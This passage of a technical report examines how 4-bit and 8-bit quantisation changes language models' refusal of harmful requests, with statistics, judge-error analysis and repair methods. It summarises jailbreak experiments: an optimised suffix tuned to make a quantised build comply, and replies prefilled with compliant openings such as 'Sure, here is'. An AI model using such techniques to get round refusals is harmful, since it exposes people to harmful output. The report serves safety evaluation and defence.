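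| InFoBench | More instructions followed | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| WildChat | More ordinary requests answered well | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% |

On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse, the INT4 build gave 13 more compliant replies out of 300 than the original, and the AWQ build gave 11 fewer. If the samples were independent, the 95% margins would be about 6 points for INT4 and 5 for AWQ, so either change could be noise. A paired test on the same prompts might be more precise, but the paper includes no such test, repeated runs or confidence intervals. The rise of 11 points on DeceptionBench is larger than its margin of about 8.

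The AWQ build also followed fewer instructions on InFoBench, so part of its lower compliance may come from lost ability rather than greater caution. The team also put five worked examples before each prompt to make the replies more coherent. Few people who chat with a model do this, and it may affect how often the model refuses.

A separate set of multiple-choice tests showed no clear difference between damage to safety-related abilities and damage to general ones. These tests only require the model to rank given answers, so they can miss faults that appear when it writes its own.

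Tests on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show why a judge needs a label for incoherent text. The team gave it 450 SORRY-Bench requests and separately marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

| Qwen3-1.7B | bf16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests fulfilled | 56.67% | 59.78% | 60.22% | 77.56% |
| Incoherent replies | 3.11% | 3.78% | 7.55% | 42.00% |

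At INT4, the two rows add up to more than 100%. The judge labelled 349 of the 450 replies as fulfilling the request, and the repetition check marked 189 as incoherent, so at least 88 received both labels. At most 261 replies (58.0%) were both coherent and harmful, compared with at least 241 (53.6%) for the bf16 model. The share of requests that drew a coherent harmful reply therefore rose by at most 4.4 points, not 20.9, and it may have fallen.

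The compliance rate also depends on whether the denominator includes incoherent replies. The INT4 build produced coherent text less often than the bf16 build, but at least 61% of its coherent replies complied, compared with at most 58% for bf16.

Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for a suffix that would make the INT4 build of Qwen3-4B comply while the bf16 model refused. Because the search aimed for both outcomes, it isn't a simple test of whether an attack transfers. They tuned the suffix on 24 requests and tested it on 426 others. SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned Mistral-7B judge and a keyword rule that looked for refusal phrases each labelled the replies.

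| Labels and condition | bf16 complied | INT4 complied | Gap, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model judge, no suffix | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.2 |
| Model judge, suffix | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.6 |
| Keyword rule, no suffix | 38.26% | 46.24% | 8.0 |
| Keyword rule, suffix | 44.60% | 80.05% | 35.5 |

Without the suffix, the two methods give nearly the same results. With it, many INT4 replies begin by agreeing to help but contain little that is harmful, and the keyword rule counts these as successes. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of INT4 replies that opened with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. The bf16 model's compliance fell by 3.3 points when scored by the model judge but rose by 6.3 points when scored by the keyword rule.

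8.2 points of the 13.6-point gap existed before the suffix was added, according to the model judge's labels. Most of the other 5.4 points came from the bf16 model refusing more, as the INT4 build's compliance rose by only 2.1 points. The experiment shows that the two versions react differently to the same text, but it is weak evidence that the suffix jailbreaks the INT4 build.

The bf16 model's SORRY-Bench score also differed between the two experiments, from 14.67% in the first to 35.92% in the second. The team attributes this to the change of judge, although the five worked examples may have contributed. The 21-point difference is about as large as the study's biggest quantisation effect on SORRY-Bench, so combining figures from the two experiments would be a mistake.

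### How a judge's errors can change a ranking

A judge can be equally accurate on average for two families and still favour one of them. Suppose that a share p of a model's replies is truly harmful. The judge flags a share t of those harmful replies, and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The measured ASR is then

t · p + f · (1 − p)

In this invented example, the judge more often labels family Y's harmless replies as harmful, perhaps because they discuss a topic at length before declining.

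| | Family X | Family Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly harmful replies (p) | 25% | 20% |
| Harmful replies flagged (t) | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless replies flagged (f) | 2% | 15% |
| Measured ASR | 24% | 30% |

Y is safer by 5 points but appears less safe by 6. A larger sample wouldn't correct this.

The problem has less effect on comparisons between a build and its own original. If t and f are the same for both, the measured shift is (t − f) times the true shift. With Y's values, a true rise of 10 points would be measured as a rise of 7.5. But quantisation can change how a model words its refusals, as Kadadekar found, and it can produce broken text, so the judge's error rates may differ between the original and the build.

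*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that a judge's accuracy varies with the model whose replies it scores. The study compared the verdicts of four safety judges with human labels on replies from four models under five attacks. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Half the replies in this comparison were harmful, so guessing would have scored 50%.

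Those accuracies are for hard cases, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. A judge that does little better than guessing on this set may still do well on a full set of replies. The human labellers also counted partial compliance as harmful, and a judge with a different definition of harmful would lose accuracy for that reason alone.

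False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, 1,000 attempts at a request the model always declines will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. People labelled 6,642 flagged replies in total and rated only 1,437 as harmful.

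Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that the other judges had all misread, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

*aiXamine* reports a correlation of 0.985 between the scores from two general-purpose judges, GPT-oss-120B and Gemma 3 27B. The two sets of scores follow a similar order, but the correlation would be just as high if one judge scored everything 10 points lower. Each score is also an average over a group of tests, so errors on individual replies can cancel out.

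### Over-refusal on prompts that look like jailbreaks

Harmless requests written like jailbreaks help show whether a build that complies less has become better at recognising harm. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate changed at 4 bits in Kaya's study, on 210 such requests and 250 plain harmless ones.

| Model | Plain harmless requests | Harmless requests written like jailbreaks |
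|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.2 | −8.6 |

The other column suggests that the Llama build refuses requests written in the jailbreak style more often, whether or not they are harmful. With only the plain requests, its lower compliance with jailbreaks would have looked like a safety gain with no drawback. Llama's rise in refusals has a 95% interval of 1.4 to 10.0 points, and Kaya treats the comparison as exploratory.

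The type of harmless prompt also affects over-refusal scores in larger comparisons. In *aiXamine*'s tests, a model's scores in its best and worst categories differed by 41.1 points on average.

### Rules for scoring

1. **Label incoherent replies separately.** Use four labels: complies, partly complies, refuses and incoherent. Decide in advance whether partial compliance counts towards ASR. Report the share of all prompts that drew a coherent harmful reply, and also the share of coherent replies that complied.

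2. **Judge the content of the whole reply.** The judge needs to see both the request and the reply, and to decide whether the reply provides what the request asked for. A keyword count is useful mainly for comparison with older audits. It can't score prefilled replies, because the tester has already written the part where a refusal phrase would normally appear.

3. **Treat every build the same way.** Hide the model's name and format from the judge, and keep the judge's version and instructions fixed.

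4. **Add a second judge from another family.** Ideally, neither judge comes from a family in the comparison. Banterhearts used Qwen2.5-7B to label replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, among others, so a shared idea of what counts as a refusal could have affected the labels.

5. **Have people label the disagreements.** Add a random sample of replies on which the judges agree, because errors that both judges make appear only there. Kaya used a similar design with one judge, adding random pairs of replies (one from the original, one from the build) that the judge had labelled the same. Sample each family and build separately, so that the tester can estimate t and f for each. The corrected ASR is then (measured ASR − f) / (t − f), provided that t is clearly larger than f.

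6. **Match the harmless prompts to the attacks.** If the attacks use role play, include harmless role-play requests, and run them on the original and on every build. A set of plain harmless requests is a useful addition, since a build's refusals can change on one set and not on the other.

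## Tracing a shift to its cause and repairing the build

If a 4-bit build still refuses more or less often than its original after the tester has matched the engine, template, prompts and judge, rounding is the likely cause. Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might shift the model's refusals in the same direction, in which case all its 4-bit builds would shift that way. Or the shift might depend on the particular rounding errors in each build, so every build would need its own test. To separate these explanations, Kaya added artificial errors of the same size to the original weights.

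### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two settings. In the prefilled setting, each model received 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each. These tokens came from a copy of the original model with its refusals disabled, so every build of a model continued the same opening. In the other setting, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the first token. All replies used greedy decoding and stopped after 128 tokens.

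The table gives the judge's results for the prefilled setting, with an 8-bit build as the null.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Labels changed, 8-bit | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift in harmful replies, 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Labels changed, 4-bit | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Shift in harmful replies, 4-bit | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

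The label changes in the 8-bit builds went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. In Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build, almost a fifth of the labels changed, but the rate stayed the same. Kaya's explanation is that a prefilled opening leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so one different early token can decide the outcome.

Random sampling changes almost as many labels as 4-bit rounding does. Between two sampled runs of the original model, labels differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. When one run used the 4-bit build instead, labels differed on 18.1% and 19.4%.

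To find a net shift, Kaya used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts whose labels differ between two builds. If quantisation had no net effect, about half of these prompts would go each way. For Qwen2.5-3B, 68 prompts drew a harmful reply only from the 4-bit build and 33 only from the original, so the rise was

(68 − 33) / 562 = 6.2 percentage points

with p = 0.0019 after correction for multiple tests. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's original complied with 54 requests that its 4-bit build declined, and the reverse happened 13 times. Its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷). It also refused more harmless requests in the same style.

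Llama's shift seems to depend on the model generating the opening words of its reply. When Kaya started the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3 and was no longer significant.

Kaya first saw Llama's 14.5-point shift on 200 development prompts, then confirmed the shift on the 400 new ones. The second set was necessary because the development prompts could overstate a shift. Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often on the development prompts but only 3.8 points more often on the new ones.

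### How large is Qwen2.5-3B's shift?

Three sets of labels show the prefilled 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B producing more harmful replies. The increase is 6.2 points using the main judge's labels, 11.0 using those from Llama Guard 3 (a safety classifier) and 19.4 using Kaya's own.

Much of the gap between Kaya and the main judge is related to the 128-token limit, which 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached. Many of these replies open with a caution, start to comply and are then cut short. The judge usually counted a reply only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to deliver it.

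The 19.4-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labelled differently. In 34 of them only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original model's was, which adds 4.4 points to the estimate. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs that the judge had labelled the same. Twenty-five of those pairs represent 393 prompts on which the judge found neither reply harmful, so each one counts as about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points. A handful of labels therefore accounts for most of the estimate. The labels are good evidence that harmful replies increased, but they don't measure the size of the increase well.

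### Artificial errors of the same size

The 4-bit build's weights are W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya made 16-bit models by adding other errors to W in place of E. The table applies the same steps to the four weights from the earlier rounding example, which have errors of −0.02, +0.02, −0.04 and 0.

| Model | How Kaya made the error | | | | |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
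| Original, W | No error | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Rounded, W + E | 4-bit rounding | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Mirror, W − E | Reverse every error | 0.14 | −0.34 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled | Move the errors around within the group | 0.12 | −0.36 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian | Random noise of the same total size | 0.154 | −0.342 | 0.066 | 0.690 |
| Half, W + ½E | Halve every error | 0.11 | −0.31 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
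| Double, W + 2E | Double every error | 0.08 | −0.28 | −0.04 | 0.70 |

The size of an error here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This size is 0.049 for the rounded, mirror, shuffled and Gaussian rows.

Before running these controls in full, Kaya checked that W + E, stored as an ordinary 16-bit model, predicted text almost exactly as the real 4-bit build did. In the full tests, W + E reproduced both shifts (+4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B). The shifts therefore come from the changed weights, not from the routines that compute with 4-bit codes.

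| Model | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled models | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian models | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random models | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

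The random models moved in both directions and averaged close to zero. The two mirror estimates had the opposite sign to the real builds' shifts, although neither differed significantly from zero. If the models reacted in one direction to any error of this size, the random and mirror models would have shifted the same way as the real builds. The effect of the real error also grew steadily as Kaya scaled it up.

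A linear approximation produces the same pattern:

shift ≈ a · Σ gᵢEᵢ

Here a is the scale of the error, Eᵢ is the error in weight i, and gᵢ is how much the compliance rate changes as that weight increases. Reversing the sign of every error reverses the shift, and doubling the errors doubles it. Random errors make the sum positive about as often as negative.

Llama-3.2-3B doesn't fit this pattern perfectly. The part of its shift that reverses with the error is half the difference between the real build and the mirror, (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points. The part that doesn't reverse is half their sum, (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points. Up to about a third of the drop could therefore be a general reaction to disturbed weights.

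The half-error version of Llama shows why a quality check can miss a shift. The likelihood it assigned to harmless replies changed by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a perplexity test to detect, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

### What the controls establish

Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error, not just its size. The results are good evidence that the size of an error isn't enough to predict which way a model will shift. They are weaker evidence that rounding errors are unusual, because random errors can also have substantial effects. Gaussian errors raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points in one model, and shuffled errors lowered it by 7.3 points in another.

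Llama's six random shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the use of only six random errors. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only on the two cases that had already shifted, which makes the real build more likely to look extreme compared with the controls. The results are consistent with rounding acting like another random error of the same size, with its own effect on refusal.

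The study has other limits. It covers three small models from two developers, with one reply per prompt. Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only the prefilled replies. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen family.

Real quantisers also produce very different errors. Kaya measured the cosine similarity between each one's errors and those of the default mlx-lm rounding. The median was about 0.3 for GPTQ and 0.1 for MXFP4, where 0 means no relation.

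| 4-bit build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mlx-lm default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | broken build | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Qwen's shift persists under AWQ but not MXFP4, and Llama's persists under MXFP4 but not AWQ. Bits per weight don't explain the differences. A version of the default format with smaller groups uses 5.00 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, but it raised Qwen's rate of harmful replies by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's but caused no significant net shift.

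Two audits of different 4-bit builds of one model can therefore get different results even if neither contains a mistake. This doesn't settle the disagreement over Llama-3.2-3B under AWQ, because the engines, prompts and labels also differed.

### Which replies change first

Other research examines which decisions quantisation changes. It centres on the margin, or how strongly a model prefers its top option over the next best. For refusal, this could be the log-probability of a refusing first token minus that of a complying one. Quantisation shifts the margin slightly, and the decision flips if the margin crosses zero.

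*Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) gave an early version of this account. Its 16-bit and 4-bit models assigned nearly the same probabilities to most tokens, but sometimes produced different tokens when the two most likely were almost tied.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned the idea into a formula. If quantisation adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the chance of a flip is

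P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a decision with a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time, while one with a margin of 2 flips 2% of the time.

They tested this on reward models, which score replies so that a system can choose between them. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantiser, 89% to 100% of the flips had margins smaller than 2σ. The formula predicts the total number of flips less reliably. It overestimated the total in all 30 combinations and underestimated it for some chat models acting as judges. For one build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would change, but 37.6% did.

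Other studies also find that decisions with small margins flip first. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which compresses a small decision model, the original margin alone separated flipped from unflipped decisions with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* covers 50 quantised models and finds that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Refusal has been studied less, but Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam (2026) in which the refusals that were weakest at full precision were the ones that broke.

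This can explain why a model's refusals survive while other behaviour changes. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusal stayed intact at lower precision while bias in open-ended answers got worse, and attributes this to refusals having wider margins. Its model assumes that σ doubles with each bit removed, so the noise is 16 times as large at 4 bits as at 8.

Kaya's 8-bit builds changed about half as many labels as the 4-bit ones, far more than a 16-fold difference in noise would suggest. A single margin per prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation. A reply involves many token choices, each with its own margin.

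The spread of the margins affects how suddenly refusals fail. Xu and colleagues model refusal under key-value cache quantisation as a linear decision with added noise. If most requests have similar margins, their refusals collapse at about the same precision, whereas refusals disappear more gradually as precision falls if the margins vary widely.

### Do margins shrink, or move both ways?

Researchers disagree about what quantisation does to margins on average. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen language models, and Kaya summarises their finding as margins shrinking instead of picking up random noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives their formula as

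m′ ≈ c · m + b

where m′ is the margin after quantisation and c is usually below 1. Shrinking alone can't flip a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive c stays positive. A flip also needs the offset b or some scatter around the line. When *Sirius-Tiamat* applied this formula to its own model, the only part that held for every kind of compression was that flips occur at small margins.

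*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found no general tendency for compression to narrow the margin between nearly tied tokens. Across 372 settings, the margin shrank a median of 50.4% of the time. Standard compression methods also changed about as many token choices as random noise that altered the model's predictions by the same amount. These tests used mathematics problems, exam questions and encyclopedia text, so the results might differ for harmful requests.

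Felicio's result and Kaya's are compatible because rounding can change about as many decisions as random noise does and still shift the decisions on one group of prompts in a particular direction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model refuses 200 prompts with a margin of +0.5 and complies with 200 others with a margin of −0.5. If quantisation adds noise with σ = 1, about 62 decisions flip in each direction, so the compliance rate stays the same. If the build's errors also raise every margin by 0.3, about 42 refusals turn into compliance and 84 compliant replies turn into refusals. Compliance then falls by 10 points, while churn rises only from 31% to 32%.

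The original model's margins show which prompts are at risk, but not the extra 0.3. Kaya's controls suggest that this push depends on the individual build, and they provide no way to calculate it in advance. *QuantiBias* assumes that the average push is about zero, so under its model unwanted replies can only become more common as precision falls. That doesn't always hold, since Llama-3.2-3B's compliance dropped.

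Shewale and colleagues also found that the direction of the shift depended on the quantiser. On mathematics problems with persuasive wrong answers, plain 4-bit rounding changed reward models' judgements from right to wrong in 146 cases and from wrong to right in 54. With the NF4 format, more judgements changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

### The refusal direction

Looking inside the model might seem a more direct way to predict a shift. Kaya draws on Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal. Activity further along this direction makes refusal more likely, and removing the direction prevents most refusals.

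Quantisation barely changes the refusal direction. Kaya cites a study by Chhabra and Khalili (2025) in which the cosine similarity between the directions before and after 8-bit and AWQ quantisation was above 0.99. Kadadekar's probes gave a similar result even for builds that had lost many refusals, and Banterhearts advises against using this similarity as a safety test.

A prompt's position along a direction can change even when the direction is stable. Kaya measured this position, called the projection, just before each model began to write. In the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, the projection fell by 0.80 on the prefilled requests, as its increase in harmful replies would suggest. It fell by 0.36 with half the error and by 2.16 with double the error. Llama-3.2-3B's projection rose slightly on the jailbreak prompts, by 0.13, as its drop in compliance would suggest.

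But the projection also moved when behaviour didn't. A Gaussian version of Qwen2.5-3B had a projection 0.66 lower without becoming more compliant, and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61 without a shift in behaviour. The default 4-bit build's projection fell by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, almost twice as much as on the prefilled requests, yet its compliance didn't rise. For Llama, doubling the error produced the largest drop in compliance but moved the projection opposite to the expected direction.

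The rank correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 across Qwen's 15 builds (p = 0.10) and −0.54 across Llama's 14 (p = 0.047). A lower projection may contribute to a loss of refusal, but these correlations are too weak for a tester to use the projection instead of reading the replies.

### Replacing a failing build

Before replacing a build, the tester can repeat Kaya's check by unpacking the build's weights to 16 bits and running them in the same engine. If the shift remains, it comes from the weights. If it disappears, the fault is probably in the engine's low-precision routines, and another file in the same format may not help.

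The simplest replacement is an 8-bit build. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds had a significant shift after correction for multiple tests. The closest was Llama-3.2-3B's Q8_0 build, which complied 2.8 points less often than the original. 8-bit builds need more memory, about 8.5 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at Q8_0 compared with 4.9 GB at Q4_K_M.

If an 8-bit build won't fit, another 4-bit build may work, but Kaya's results give no general rule for choosing one. Q4_K_M shifted neither of the two models Kaya tried it on, so it is a reasonable first candidate. Using slightly more bits didn't help Qwen2.5-3B. Smaller groups still gave a rise of 4.1 points, and a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit weights gave 8.0.

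A replacement can also introduce a new fault. MXFP4 removed Qwen2.5-3B's shift, but in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, the build continued past the end of its turn and made up the user's next message. The fault still occurred in 8.5% of replies after Kaya unpacked the weights to 16 bits, so the engine wasn't the cause.

A tester who tries several builds and keeps the one with the smallest shift will tend to pick one whose result was partly luck. The chosen build therefore needs a second test on new prompts, including harmless ones.

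### Patching a finished build

Repair makes sense when no available build is acceptable. *Q-resafe* trains a quantised build to behave more like its original, in three steps:

1. Send the same prompts to both models. Mark the original's reply as preferred and the build's reply as rejected, so that nobody has to label them by hand.
2. Score each weight by the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much it affects the replies. Select the highest-scoring weights as critical to safety, and repeat the selection during training.
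3. Train only those weights by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and round the updates so that the build stays at low precision.

DPO minimises

L = −E[ log S( β · d(preferred) − β · d(rejected) ) ]

where d(y) is how much the log-probability of reply y has risen since training began, S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the gap between the two replies widens. The margin account suggests why this could help, because a wider gap is harder for rounding errors to close.

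The table shows how the result for Llama-2-7B-Chat varied with the share of weights that the patch could change.

| Share of weights updated | ASR | GPU hours |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

*Q-resafe* describes its patch as changing only the most essential weights, but its default setting selects 60% of the weights. The selection mainly saves time. On a build made with QLoRA, a method that combines quantisation with fine-tuning, ordinary DPO and *Q-resafe* both cut the ASR from 42.3% to 2.4%, but DPO took 3.8 GPU hours and *Q-resafe* took 1.2. The original model's ASR was 0.3%, and some of the increase in the QLoRA build may have come from the fine-tuning rather than the rounding.

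For AWQ, *Q-resafe* skips the training, keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantises the rest. During quantisation, Al Hakim and colleagues' critical weight protection similarly protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. *Q-resafe*'s ASRs in the table are averages over six sampling settings.

| Model | Original | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | 4-bit with protected weights |
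|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 10.3% |

Protecting the weights brings ASR almost back to the original's level in both models. However, if the default share of 60% applied here too, the average would be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than an 8-bit build uses.

The 8-bit builds shifted almost as far as the 4-bit ones, so the template, engine or settings may have contributed to the shift.

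There is limited evidence that *Q-resafe* works across model families. The method worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, but the experiments that varied the share of weights used only Llama. After quantisation with ordinary chat data, the patched build's ASR was 1.5 points higher than the original model's for Llama and 0.9 points higher for Gemma. The main results measure usefulness with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, general benchmarks that do not specifically test over-refusal.

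### Protecting refusal during quantisation

Wee and colleagues change the objective of quantisation instead of repairing its result. Their method multiplies a layer's weights W by a matrix T and its inputs X by the inverse of T. Without rounding, this changes nothing:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

With rounding, the choice of T affects the errors. The method looks for the T that minimises the contrastive alignment loss

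L = L_pull − α · L_push

L_pull measures how far the quantised model is from the original chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. L_push measures how far it is from the base model, which has had no chat training, on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. Minimising the loss pulls the quantised model towards the chat model and pushes it away from the base model. This repair uses only 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts, but it requires access to the base model.

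The experiments round both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than the weight-only formats most people run. Safety here means accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. Wee and colleagues built on the OSTQuant method.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | With contrastive loss | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 51% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 73% |
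| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 10% |

The published tests varied α and the number of tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same SafetyBench measure. The gain is largest on that model, at 2.6 points, compared with only 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. The settings may suit Llama better, but the scores are also noisy. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score fell from 58.7 to 58.1 when α was raised from 0.2 to 0.5, then rose to 60.1 at 0.75. Picking the best setting on the same test makes the result for that model look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

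SafetyBench also doesn't measure refusal. Wee and colleagues plot ASR on plain harmful requests for Qwen2-7B, where their method did best on both measures, but their main comparison across models has no refusal results. That comparison also leaves out Mistral-7B, which they list among the models tested.

Neither repair study's main results include a Q4_K_M build or a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so someone with a failing 3-billion-parameter build has no direct evidence that either method will work. Each method also produces new weights with their own errors, so a repaired build needs the same tests as any other.

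## What evidence each claim needs

Claims about quantised models range from "This file refuses as often as its original", which covers one build, to "4-bit quantisation is fine for well-trained models", which covers many families, tools and attacks. The wider claims rest on tests of single builds, so the test for one build comes first.

### Comparing one build with its original

The tester sends the same prompts to the original and the build, then counts the pairs of labels. These are Kaya's counts for Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts:

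| | 4-bit build complies | 4-bit build doesn't comply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original complies | 126 | 54 |
| Original doesn't comply | 13 | 207 |

McNemar's test uses only the 67 prompts whose labels differ. Kaya's exact test gave p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, and a quick approximation gives almost the same answer:

z = (54 − 13) / √(54 + 13) = 41 / 8.2 = 5.0

Any value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

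The size of the shift matters as much as the p-value. Here it is (13 − 54)/400 = −10.3 points, and its standard error is

√(54 + 13 − 41²/400) / 400 = 2.0 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −14 to −6 points.

Pairing makes the test much more precise. Someone who kept only the two compliance rates, 45.0% and 34.8%, and treated them as independent samples would get a standard error of 3.4 points and need about three times as many prompts to match the paired test's precision.

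With several replies per prompt, the tester can score each prompt by its share of harmful replies and calculate the interval by resampling prompts. Five replies to each of 400 prompts still count as 400 prompts, because replies to one prompt tend to be alike. The same applies to rewordings of one question, so Kaya resampled the 120 questions in SORRY-Bench, which has several versions of each, instead of the individual prompts.

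### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts depends on the smallest shift worth detecting and on the churn. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists), it is

n = (1.96 · √c + 0.84 · √(c − d²))² / d²

where c is the churn and d is the shift, both as fractions.

| Churn | 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
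| 6% | 521 | 186 | Impossible |
| 12% | 1,045 | 375 | 92 |
| 18% | 1,568 | 563 | 139 |

One cell is impossible because a shift can't be larger than the churn. A pilot run gives a rough estimate of churn, and planning for a slightly higher figure is safer.

Kaya's prefilled test had 562 prompts, just enough to detect a 5-point shift in the two of its three models that had 18% churn. The audit by Li, Huang and colleagues had 100 prompts, which at 12% churn is enough to reliably detect only shifts of nearly 10 points or more.

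Kaya's check on the artificial errors shows the problem with small samples. On the first 150 prompts, the 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by +0.7 points with the real rounding error added, and the 4-bit build shifted by +4.7, which looked like a failure. On all 562 prompts, the two shifts were close.

### "Not significant" doesn't mean "unchanged"

On the jailbreak prompts, Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build shifted by −2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +2.0. The shift isn't significant, but the data are also consistent with a real drop of 6 points. Blagojevich and Sunderland found no changes in 2,400 decisions after restarting llama.cpp, but even that result allows a true rate of change of up to 0.15%.

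To claim that a build matches its original, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester sets a margin, the largest shift that would still count as a match, and checks whether the data rule out a larger shift in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and a build passes both if the 90% interval for its shift lies inside the margin.

Kaya used a margin of 5 points. In the prefilled test of Llama-3.2-3B, 52 prompts drew a harmful reply only from the original and 52 only from the 4-bit build. The calculation is:

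1. The shift is (52 − 52)/562 = 0.
2. Its standard error is √104 / 562 = 1.8 points.
3. The 90% interval is 0 ± 1.645 × 1.8, or −3.0 to +3.0 points.

The interval lies inside ±5, so the build passes. Qwen3-4B passes too, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.4. But both results use the judge's labels. With Kaya's own labels, which cover far fewer replies, the intervals are −9.1 to +10.7 for Llama and −10.8 to +0.3 for Qwen3-4B, and neither model passes.

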